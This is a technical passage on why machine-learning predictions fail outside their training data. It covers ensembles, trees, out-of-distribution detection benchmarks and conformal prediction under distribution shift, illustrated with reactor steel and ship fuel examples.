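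Agreement among the members of an ensemble is weak evidence that a prediction is right when conditions fall outside the data, because the members usually share a design, a training method and most of their data, and so can share an error. Even under familiar conditions, the ten steel networks of Jacobs and colleagues agreed more closely than their errors justified.

#### Tree models

A regression tree sorts cases into groups by applying a series of tests, such as whether the fluence is above 3 × 10¹⁹, and predicts one fixed value for each group. A random forest averages many trees trained on different random samples. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

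A tree cannot place a dividing line above the highest value in its training data, so the tree models in the earlier glazing example repeated the value from the edge of their data. Likewise, if the steel data stop at a fluence of 4 and the other inputs stay the same, the spread among the trees' predictions is the same at 8 as at 4. The predictions may be close together and all wrong, and the spread will not grow with distance beyond the data.

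#### ReLU networks

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so along any line leading away from the data, it eventually changes at a constant rate.

For numerical predictions, the spread within an ensemble of these networks grows as a warning only if its members have different slopes. Suppose three networks all predict 48 °C at a fluence of 4 and continue with slopes of 11, 12 and 13 °C per unit of fluence. At a fluence of 8, they predict 92, 96 and 100 °C. The spread has grown to 8 °C, but it is still far too small to include curve B.

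For classification, the straight pieces can push the stated probability towards 100 per cent. The network computes an output for each class and converts the differences between outputs into probabilities. Suppose two classes start with equal outputs and the gap between them grows by 0.5 with each unit of distance. The leading class then has a probability of 73 per cent after 2 units, 99.3 per cent after 10 and 99.995 per cent after 20. The probability levels off below 100 per cent only if the leading classes have equal slopes. An input far from the training data can therefore receive a higher probability than any training case.

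### Ship speeds and the flat response

A study of cargo ships' fuel use shows how much an unnoticed failure of this kind can matter. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) trained models to predict a ship's annual fuel consumption from its characteristics and hourly tracking data. Their data for dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and ore, cover 2,443 ship-years from 2019 to 2021.

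Shipping is a good test because engineers have a formula for how speed affects fuel use. A main engine's power rises with roughly the cube of speed, while the time needed to cover a fixed distance falls. Sailing 10 per cent slower should therefore save about 19 per cent of the main engine's fuel over the same distance, if the engine's efficiency stays the same.

Every trained model predicted the ships' total fuel use in 2021, a year withheld from training, to within a few per cent. The engineering calculation was 6.5 per cent too high. Kasahara and colleagues then changed all the recorded speeds at sea by between −20 and +10 per cent, kept distances fixed, and ran the models again. The purely data-driven models predicted almost no change in fuel use, and some predicted that faster ships would burn less.

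The difference could reverse a policy decision. With fuel at $600 a tonne and carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, the engineering calculation showed that slowing the ships down would save more than the longer voyages cost, while the data-driven models showed a loss.

#### How much of this was extrapolation?

To isolate the effect of the trees, Kasahara and colleagues replaced the reported fuel use with values from the engineering formula, so that they knew the correct response. Linear regressions reproduced it exactly, because the formula's value was among their inputs. The tree models' predictions flattened towards the edges of the speed range, most of all with gradient boosting. This flattening was too small to explain the nearly flat response in the real data, which also appeared in data-driven models without trees. Measurement errors did not explain the nearly flat response either.

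The trees did worse when the new cases were clearly outside the training data. After training on three quarters of the fleet by size, they tended to predict too much fuel for the smallest ships and too little for the largest, as expected if they return the values learned at the edge of the training data. Models trained on container ships and applied to dry bulk ships, or the reverse, had large errors.

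Checking how far the inputs were from the training data would have caught the change of ship type but not the speed problem. When the models were applied to the other ship type, at least 90 per cent of cases were further from the training data than 95 per cent of the training cases were. When speeds fell by 20 per cent, only 10 per cent of cases were that far away, compared with the 5 per cent expected for familiar data. The models could respond wrongly to speed even when the inputs were close to the training data.

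The engineering formula is an assumption, because nobody observed the same ships making the same voyages at other speeds. When Kasahara and colleagues fitted the engine-efficiency curve to the data, it differed significantly from the standard one. To address this, they combined the engineering formula with a data-driven correction that does not take speed as an input, so it can adjust the overall level of fuel use but cannot flatten the response to speed. This design is sensible where the physical law is well established, but it keeps any error in that law.

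### A tree with Gaussian processes in its leaves

Another remedy is to replace the fixed value at each end point, or leaf, of a tree with a model that can extrapolate. Andonovikj and colleagues put a Gaussian process in each leaf. Their tree makes oblique splits, which divide the data by weighted sums of several inputs, and treats the weights as uncertain.

A new case first reaches a leaf. The model then measures its Mahalanobis distance d from the centre of that leaf's training cases and calculates a weight:

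w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − τ)/T))

The threshold τ marks the edge of the leaf's data, and T sets how gradual the change is. The prediction and its variance are

prediction = (1 − w) × leaf average + w × Gaussian process prediction

variance = (1 − w) × ε² + w × Gaussian process variance

where ε² is a small fixed value. With τ = 5 and T = 1, the Gaussian process has a weight of 12 per cent at a distance of 3, 50 per cent at 5 and 95 per cent at 8. The model repeats these steps with different samples of the uncertain dividing lines, averages the predictions, and adds their spread to the uncertainty.

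Andonovikj and colleagues tested the ordinary tree and the new version on artificial data. The outcome was 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, and all three inputs ran from 0 to 1 in training, so the largest possible training outcome was about 6. The test inputs were between 1.3 and 2, where the average outcome is 9.9. The ordinary tree could not predict much above 6. The new version had a substantially lower error, and its uncertainty estimate rose with distance from the training range.

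This evidence is encouraging but limited. A straight line is easy to extend beyond the data, and the rise in uncertainty is partly built in, because the formula keeps the variance within a leaf close to a fixed minimum inside the range of the data. Andonovikj and colleagues also compared the two trees on 20 real data sets, and the new tree had lower errors on 14. But the test cases came from the same conditions as the training cases, and the researchers chose the kernel by its error on the test cases, which favours the new tree. For reactor steel, the main benefit would probably be the warning, because the Gaussian process still returns to its prior far from the data.

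### Scores for classifiers

Most research on out-of-distribution detection concerns image classifiers. The usual task is to recognise an image that belongs to none of the training classes, such as a photograph of a dog given to a network that can only classify images as cars or trucks. A detector scores each image and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

A network processes an image through several layers. The last hidden layer produces a list of numbers called features, φ(x), and the network combines them into one output zₖ for each class. A function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

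pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

where C is the number of classes. Four scores are widely used:

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | the largest pₖ | low value |
| Energy | −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) | high value |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | smallest (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) over all classes c | high value |
| Nearest-neighbour distance on features | distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training image's features | high value |

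In the third row, μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. The last two scores are the distances from the previous section, applied to features instead of raw inputs. Detectors often rescale the features to the same length first.

These scores date from the field's early years. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability as a simple baseline in 2016. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to features in 2018, Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score in 2020, and Yiyou Sun and colleagues used nearest neighbours in 2022. Newer detectors mostly refine these ideas.

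Some invented outputs show how the first two scores differ. The classifier's classes are airplane, dog and truck:

| Image | Outputs | Maximum probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airplane | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| An airplane and a dog | 8, 8, 1 | 0.50 | −8.7 |
| A teapot | 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | −3.0 |
| A bridge | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 | −1.9 |

Each output for the teapot is 7 lower than for the airplane. Softmax uses only the differences between outputs, so the two images have the same probabilities. Energy also depends on the size of the outputs, so it separates them. A limit of 0.9 on maximum probability would flag the bridge and the picture with two familiar objects but miss the teapot. A limit of −5 on energy would flag only the teapot and the bridge.

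Energy works well here because the unfamiliar images produce small outputs. But a ReLU network can produce large outputs for an image far enough from the data, and such an image could pass both tests.

### Two measures of a detector

The first common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4 for strangeness and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

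The second is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR@95. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then counts the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. A lower share is better. A false positive here is a missed warning, because "detection" refers to accepting familiar images. The 5 per cent of familiar images that the detector rejects are false alarms.

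AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. FPR@95 describes one threshold, so it is closer to what a user would experience.

### Benchmark results for near and far cases

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides unfamiliar images into near and far groups. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the groups as differing in how close their meaning is to that of the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the near group includes CIFAR-100 photographs of other objects. The far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

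The results below come from two papers. *AOE* (2026) tested maximum softmax probability and averaged its results over each group. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a newer detector that uses a vision-language model, which can compare a picture with any phrase. The results from the second paper are for single image collections.

| Familiar images | Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
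|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum probability | near group | 0.88 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum probability | far group | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum probability | near group | 0.80 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum probability | far group | 0.78 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision-language | near: CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision-language | far: handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0% |
| ImageNet | Vision-language | near: NINCO | 0.84 | 61% |
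| ImageNet | Vision-language | far: textures | 0.97 | 18% |

The vision-language detector detects handwritten digits almost perfectly but misses most of the near cases. Far cases are usually easier to detect than near ones, though they are slightly harder for maximum probability on CIFAR-100. The near and far groups reflect what the images mean to people, and a network's outputs do not have to follow the same order.

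#### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

A harder test uses images that people had mistaken for examples of familiar classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes such images from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Other researchers had rechecked all 50,000 labels in that set and could not assign 2,597 of the images to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled as an electric ray.

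They tried 21 detectors with one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. These are the best results for several collections:

| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 6% |
| NINCO | near | 17% |
| Textures | far | 21% |
| SSB-hard | near | 33% |
| Mislabelled images from ImageNet itself | not in OpenOOD | 65% |

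These figures are optimistic because each row shows the result for whichever detector did best, while a user would have to choose one detector before knowing what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive. Some of the older collections also contain a few images of familiar objects, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong.

Results can also be similar on one of the two measures but different on the other. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.84 on the mislabelled images and 0.83 on another difficult collection. At the 95 per cent threshold, however, they missed 65 per cent of the mislabelled images and 48 per cent of those in the other collection.

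#### Detectors tuned on unfamiliar data

Some developers improve a detector by showing it examples of unfamiliar images. They normally check it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead tested detectors on a collection that had played no part in the tuning. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and six types of network for CIFAR-100. These are the average AUROC values:

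| What the tuning used | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, set on a separate collection | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 13 summary values | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All internal features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

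Using all the features seemed to raise AUROC on ImageNet by almost 0.10, but only about 0.025 of the gain remained on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse than one developed without any unfamiliar images, because it had largely learned to recognise a particular collection.

Lee and Kang explain the loss with a formula. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image in the new collection, measured in the feature space. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the collections used for tuning. For a linear detector, the loss in separation is

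‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

If the new collection differs from familiar images in the same direction as the old collections, θ is zero and there is no loss, but the loss can be large if the direction is new. Across the ImageNet networks, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.975.

A warning signal for reactor steel could fail in the same way. If engineers tuned it on test-reactor samples, it might respond to high flux and miss a low-flux vessel after 80 years of service.

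### Do the scores answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better scores will not solve the underlying problem. Maximum probability measures whether the classifier is uncertain between familiar classes, and feature distance measures whether the image has unusual features, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution. For example, training a network to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a dog from both.

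#### Experiments on features

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also measured how well the features of several ImageNet networks distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. For each network, they trained a separate linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two. With the largest network they tested, its AUROC on a difficult collection was still below 0.95.

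Other errors arose because the detector used too many features. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated one unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the best combinations for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what unfamiliar data the model will receive.

#### Experiments on uncertainty

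A model can be uncertain about a familiar image because more than one label is correct, as with the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of stripes as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

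The problem also appeared in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar examples. On two other collections of sentence pairs, scores based on uncertainty still classified more than 90 per cent of the examples as familiar.

Ensembles and similar methods are meant to measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They demonstrated this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, placed on top of a fixed network. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

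This argument is strongest for simple models. Enough data can fix every coefficient of a linear classifier, so its predictions become certain everywhere. With a flexible model, the data may not determine the predictions outside the range they cover. For example, a curve can follow curve A exactly up to a fluence of 4 and then bend. An ensemble could still give a warning there, but only if its members happened to bend differently.

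#### Alternatives that also fall short

Training a network to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar images improved detection on most collections, but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

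Estimating the density of the familiar data does not fully solve the problem either, because telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones correctly requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar cases, so they get the same density score. But 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the unfamiliar group as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar group.

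#### How far the objection goes

Later results partly support Li and colleagues. Lee and Kang's detectors lost most of their gains on new collections, as expected if the useful features differ between collections. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a vision-language model classified only 6 per cent of the mislabelled ImageNet images as familiar when given the names of the objects in them, but 51 per cent when given the best list of names a developer could have produced beforehand. The model's features contained enough information, but the detector needed the right names to use it.

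Other results show that an imperfect signal can still be useful. Lee and Kang's untuned score reached an AUROC of 0.89 on ImageNet. Valdenegro-Toro recommends model uncertainty as the first choice for detection, and the uncertainty of the digit classifier mentioned earlier separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97. Both sides agree that models will assign low uncertainty to some unfamiliar inputs, but they disagree about whether a signal with that flaw is worth using.

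For a decision aid, the value of these warnings depends on which mistakes matter. A warning about a photograph with two correct labels is wrong if the goal is to find unfamiliar images, but reasonable if the goal is to find predictions that someone should check. Confident errors on unfamiliar cases are more serious, and Li and colleagues show that they are common enough that low uncertainty should never count as proof that a case is familiar.

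### From images to tables

A model that predicts embrittlement from a table of measurements has a single numerical output. Maximum probability and energy scores need one output per class, so they do not apply. Valdenegro-Toro suggests using the standard deviation of the predicted outcome as the score instead. A Gaussian process or an ensemble could provide this standard deviation, though each has weaknesses outside its training data.

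If the model is a neural network, distance can be measured on its learned features, but Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. If flux made little difference to the shift in the training samples, the network might learn features that hardly depend on flux, and a vessel with an unusually low flux would look normal. Results on materials so far are discouraging, since even the best detector that Yu and colleagues applied to a network's features did little better than guessing. Measuring distance on the original inputs avoids this loss of information and is practical for a table with nine columns.

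Failure also means something different when a model predicts a number. Any label that a classifier for cars and trucks gives a dog is wrong, whereas a reactor vessel always has a true transition temperature shift, and a prediction outside the data may still be close to it. A detector for numerical predictions should therefore be judged on whether it finds large errors as well as unfamiliar inputs. AUROC and FPR@95 can measure either, as long as the tester states which cases the detector should flag.

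Lee and Kang's test applies more directly. Engineers could tune a warning on one group of unfamiliar samples, such as those from one test reactor, and then check it on a group with a different combination of flux and fluence. A good result on more samples from the first reactor would be weak evidence that the warning works on the second group.

Each column in a table has a physical meaning, so an engineer can change one input and compare the model's response with what is known about the process, as Kasahara and colleagues did with speed. This is hard to do with photographs. For a vessel, the engineer would raise the fluence from 4 to 8 × 10¹⁹ while keeping flux and composition fixed. If a tree model's predicted shift does not change, the model may be repeating the value from the edge of its data.

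## Conformal prediction when conditions change

Leverage, ensemble spread and similar signals can rank cases from more to less familiar, but they do not show how often a prediction will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a model's past errors to build intervals that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It works with any model and any pattern of errors, but its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same conditions as the old ones.

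### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For a target of 90 per cent, an engineer would:

1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of a calibration set, here 99 labelled cases kept out of training.
3. Sort the 99 errors by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
4. Use the 90th smallest error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

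If the 90th smallest error is 18 °C and the model predicts a shift of 75 °C for a new steel sample, the interval runs from 57 to 93 °C.

For n errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the rank is larger than n, the half-width is infinite, so a finite 90 per cent interval needs at least nine calibration cases and a finite 95 per cent interval needs at least 19.

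The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probability of the data as a whole. Independent cases from a single distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

Repeated measurements of the same object can break exchangeability without any change in conditions. One data set used by Lawal and colleagues contains many simulated readings from each aircraft engine. When they chose calibration readings at random, the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the calibration readings were too small to represent its errors on new engines. Intervals with a 95 per cent target covered only 90 per cent of readings from new engines. Setting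 aside whole engines for calibration raised coverage to 96 per cent and made the intervals about a third wider. Steel samples from the same surveillance capsule could cause the same problem.

#### Coverage is an average

The 90 per cent coverage applies to new cases on average, not to each one. Suppose nine in ten new vessels have a low fluence and their intervals are right 95 per cent of the time, while the intervals for the remaining high-fluence vessels are right only 45 per cent of the time. Average coverage is still exactly 90 per cent.

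Split conformal prediction pools the errors from all inputs, as *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) explains, so its interval is too wide where errors are small and too narrow where they are large. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) reduces this problem by predicting a lower and an upper limit for each case, so noisy cases can have wider intervals. The calibration step then moves both limits by the same amount.

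CQR still guarantees coverage only on average. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions. With continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed 90 per cent coverage at each one, for every possible distribution, would need intervals of infinite average length.

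The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. With 99 independent errors in each set, true coverage varies between sets around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### What happens with unfamiliar steel

Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, report how CQR intervals perform on steels increasingly unlike those in the training data. The model predicts tensile strength, the greatest pulling stress a steel can withstand, from its composition and heat treatment. The target was 90 per cent in every test:

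| What the test withheld | Achieved coverage | Average interval width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

Coverage fell by more than 53 percentage points from the first test to the last, but the intervals became only 9 per cent wider, so a user would have seen nothing unusual in the intervals for a new source. The table does not show why coverage fell, because a new source may contain different steels, measurements made differently, or both.

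Volkov and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data divided into 12 groups. Coverage averaged 90.6 per cent when they withheld random cases and 54.3 per cent when they withheld two whole groups. With whole groups withheld, coverage had a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points across runs, so a good result on one unfamiliar group is weak evidence about the next.

Coverage can stay the same when the inputs change. If a model's predictions are always wrong by exactly one unit, an interval with a half-width of one unit always contains the true value, however far the inputs move. Coverage depends on whether the errors change, and an engineer cannot observe that without new outcomes.

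### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Their method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new cases.

Suppose an engineer has all 100 cases, 99 for calibration and one new, but has lost the record of which is new. If the cases are exchangeable, each has a probability of 1/100 of being the new one. Now let p(x) be the density of inputs in the calibration data and q(x) their density among new cases. If case i is the new one, its input came from q and the other 99 came from p. The probability of this is proportional to

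q(xᵢ) × (product of p(xⱼ) over the other 99 cases) = [q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)] × (product of p(xⱼ) over all 100 cases)

The outcomes contribute the same factor whichever case is new, because P(y|x) has not changed. The product on the right is also the same for every i. This leaves the likelihood ratio, which is the case's weight:

w(xᵢ) = q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)

Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities:

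pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x₉₉) + w(x)]

where x is the input of the new case. The engineer starts with the smallest error and adds up these probabilities until they reach 0.90. The error at that point is the half-width. Since nobody knows the new case's own error, the method counts it as infinite. If all the weights are equal, the result is again the 90th smallest error.

In an invented example, 90 of 99 steel samples have a low fluence and errors of up to 20 °C. The other nine have a high fluence and errors of 22, 25, 28 and so on up to 46 °C. As the fleet ages, high-fluence cases rise from 9 to 55 per cent of the total. Each high-fluence sample therefore gets a weight of 6, and each low-fluence sample gets 0.5.

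| Method | Half-width (°C) |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 20 |
| Weighted, new case with low fluence | 43 |
| Weighted, new case with high fluence | 46 |

The unweighted interval would miss nearly all the high-fluence cases, so it would miss more than half of all new cases. Weighting corrects this, but the weighted interval depends almost entirely on the nine high-fluence samples.

#### Effective sample size

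A common formula for how much information remains after weighting is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 99² / (90 × 0.5² + 9 × 6²), or about 28. The 99 weighted samples determine the interval about as precisely as 28 equally weighted ones would.

Large weights on rare cases do not always reduce the effective sample size this much. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift in which one group has a weight of about 21 and all other cases have a weight of about 0.99. Basing a guarantee on the largest weight amounts to treating the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But the weights must average 1, so only about one calibration case in 2,000 can belong to the high-weight group, and the formula above reduces the effective sample size by only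 about a sixth.

#### A test with known weights

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by sampling some inputs more often than others, so they knew the true weights. These are the averages over 5,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90 per cent:

| Test cases and method | Achieved coverage |
|---|---|
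| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighted intervals varied more from split to split than unweighted ones. Their smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference, because unweighted intervals based on equally few calibration cases varied just as much.

In practice, an engineer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, that input's weight is c / (1 − c). This requires new inputs but not their outcomes. The method worked well on the wing data, which have only five input variables and a shift that stays within the original data.

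### When the interval becomes infinite

The new case's own weight can make the interval infinite. If 99 calibration weights average 1, they add up to 99, and a new case with weight w has a probability of w / (99 + w). Once this is above 0.10, the 99 known errors cannot add up to 0.90:

w > 0.10 × (99 + w), so 0.90 × w > 9.9, so w > 11

| Weight of the new case | Its probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
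| 1 | 1.0% | finite |
| 6 | 5.7% | finite |
| 11 | 10.0% | finite, using the largest error |
| 12 | 10.8% | infinite |
| 50 | 33.6% | infinite |

A weight above 11 means that inputs like this are more than 11 times as common among new cases as in the calibration data. An infinite interval has no value as a prediction, but it is a useful warning that the calibration set has too few relevant cases to support the target coverage.

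Lawal and colleagues found that weighted CQR often gives this warning when it should. On the five data sets where every new case was outside the training range, it returned infinite intervals for an average of 98 per cent of cases.

An infinite interval does not prove that a case is outside the support, because a small calibration set can also produce one. Under a milder shift, where old and new cases overlapped, the method still gave infinite intervals for 76 per cent of cases in the yacht hull data, where the effective sample size was 7. The share was at most 1 per cent for the four data sets with effective sample sizes above 120. Poorly estimated weights were not the cause, because using the exact weights slightly increased the share of infinite intervals, from 26 to 28 per cent, on the six data sets where Lawal and colleagues knew them.

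#### How an estimated weight can hide the gap

Where the calibration data have no support, p(x) is zero and the likelihood ratio is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that new cases occur only where calibration cases can too. But a classifier still gives a probability for any input, which usually produces a finite weight.

Suppose the steel data stop at a fluence of 4 × 10¹⁹ and the 99 calibration weights average 1. The estimated weight is 1 at a fluence of 3 × 10¹⁹ and grows by 50% with each additional 10¹⁹. At 8 × 10¹⁹ it is 7.6, which is below the limit of 11, so the interval is finite. Its half-width cannot exceed the largest calibration error. If that error is 25 °C, an interval around curve A from the earlier example would reach at most 121 °C, below curve B's 138 °C.

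Limiting extreme weights can also remove the warning. Tibshirani and colleagues kept one classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, because about 2 per cent of them would otherwise have been exactly 1 and given infinite weights. This was reasonable in their test, where the new cases came from the same data as the calibration cases, but it capped every weight at 99. With 999 calibration weights averaging 1, only a weight above 111 makes the interval infinite, so this classifier could never trigger the warning.

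Weighted CQR failed in this way on the data about concrete in the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues. All the new samples were older than any in the training data, but the method still gave finite intervals for 3 per cent of them, or about eight samples in each run. These intervals covered only 67 per cent of the outcomes, against a target of 95 per cent. Effective sample size did not reveal the problem. It was 60 in this test but only 38 under the milder shift, where the finite intervals achieved 95 per cent coverage. The formula uses only the calibration weights, so the result can be high even when the new case is outside the conditions in the data.

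#### Leaving out unsupported cases

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) addresses extreme weights more directly. It chooses weights, up to a fixed maximum, that make the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs as closely as possible. A selective version can drop new cases that the calibration data do not support. The approach was designed for classification. In tests on molecules, it reduced the gap between target and achieved coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

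Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that the coverage error is at most the sum of two main terms and a small approximation term. The first main term grows with the remaining mismatch between the inputs, and the second shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The second is so loose that, at 90 per cent confidence and an effective sample size of 100, it alone allows an error of 61 percentage points. The proof therefore shows what the method needs to control but gives little assurance about a particular data set.

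The selective version also requires the user to set a minimum acceptance level in advance. This is a drawback when none of the new cases have support, because the method must still accept some of them.

### Limits on the loss of coverage

Weighting by the likelihood ratio requires P(y|x) to stay the same. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the loss of coverage that does not need this assumption. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1 in advance, for example by giving older data less weight. If the cases are independent, then

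coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ), where vᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

With 99 equally weighted cases, each at a distance of 0.05, coverage falls by at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points. A 90 per cent interval would then cover at least 80 per cent of new cases.

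The formula also shows when reducing the weight of old data helps. Suppose 50 older cases are at a distance of 0.2 and 49 recent ones at 0.02:

| Weight of each older case | Largest loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points | 68% | 99 |
| 0.1 | 7 points | 83% | 59 |

Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss entirely, but the interval would be infinite.

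If the old and new distributions do not overlap, every distance is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues also give a tighter version that compares the distributions of the errors instead of the cases. In the earlier example of a model that is always wrong by one unit, the errors never change, so no coverage is lost. However, an engineer needs outcomes from the new conditions to measure how the errors have changed. The limit is most useful for gradual change, where experience gives some idea of how different the old data are.

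### Widening intervals for a stated shift

Some methods ask the user to state how large a shift the interval should withstand. If the distribution of errors may change by a total variation distance of up to r, coverage can fall by at most r. A formula in *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case coverage of an interval built for coverage β as

g(β) = max(0, β − r)

To keep 90 per cent coverage under a shift of r = 0.05, the engineer builds a 95 per cent interval, using the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th. At r = 0.10, the method would need the 100th smallest error, but only 99 exist, so the interval would be infinite.

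*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for two kinds of change at once. Every error may shift by a small amount, and a small share of errors may change by any amount. If the limits on these changes are 10 °C and 5 per cent, the interval's half-width becomes the 95th smallest error plus 10 °C.

These methods guarantee coverage if the actual shift is no larger than the stated one. *Robust Validation* (2020) tested a similar approach on nine regression data sets, using a different measure of shift and a stated shift of 0.01. Average coverage met the target on five data sets where standard conformal prediction had missed it. The actual shifts in those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, so the method sometimes met the target under larger shifts than its guarantee covered.

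Nobody knows how large an allowance to state for the 80-year vessel. Curve B is 42 °C above curve A at a fluence of 8, but the measurements up to a fluence of 4 give no reason to choose 42 °C instead of 5 °C or 100 °C.
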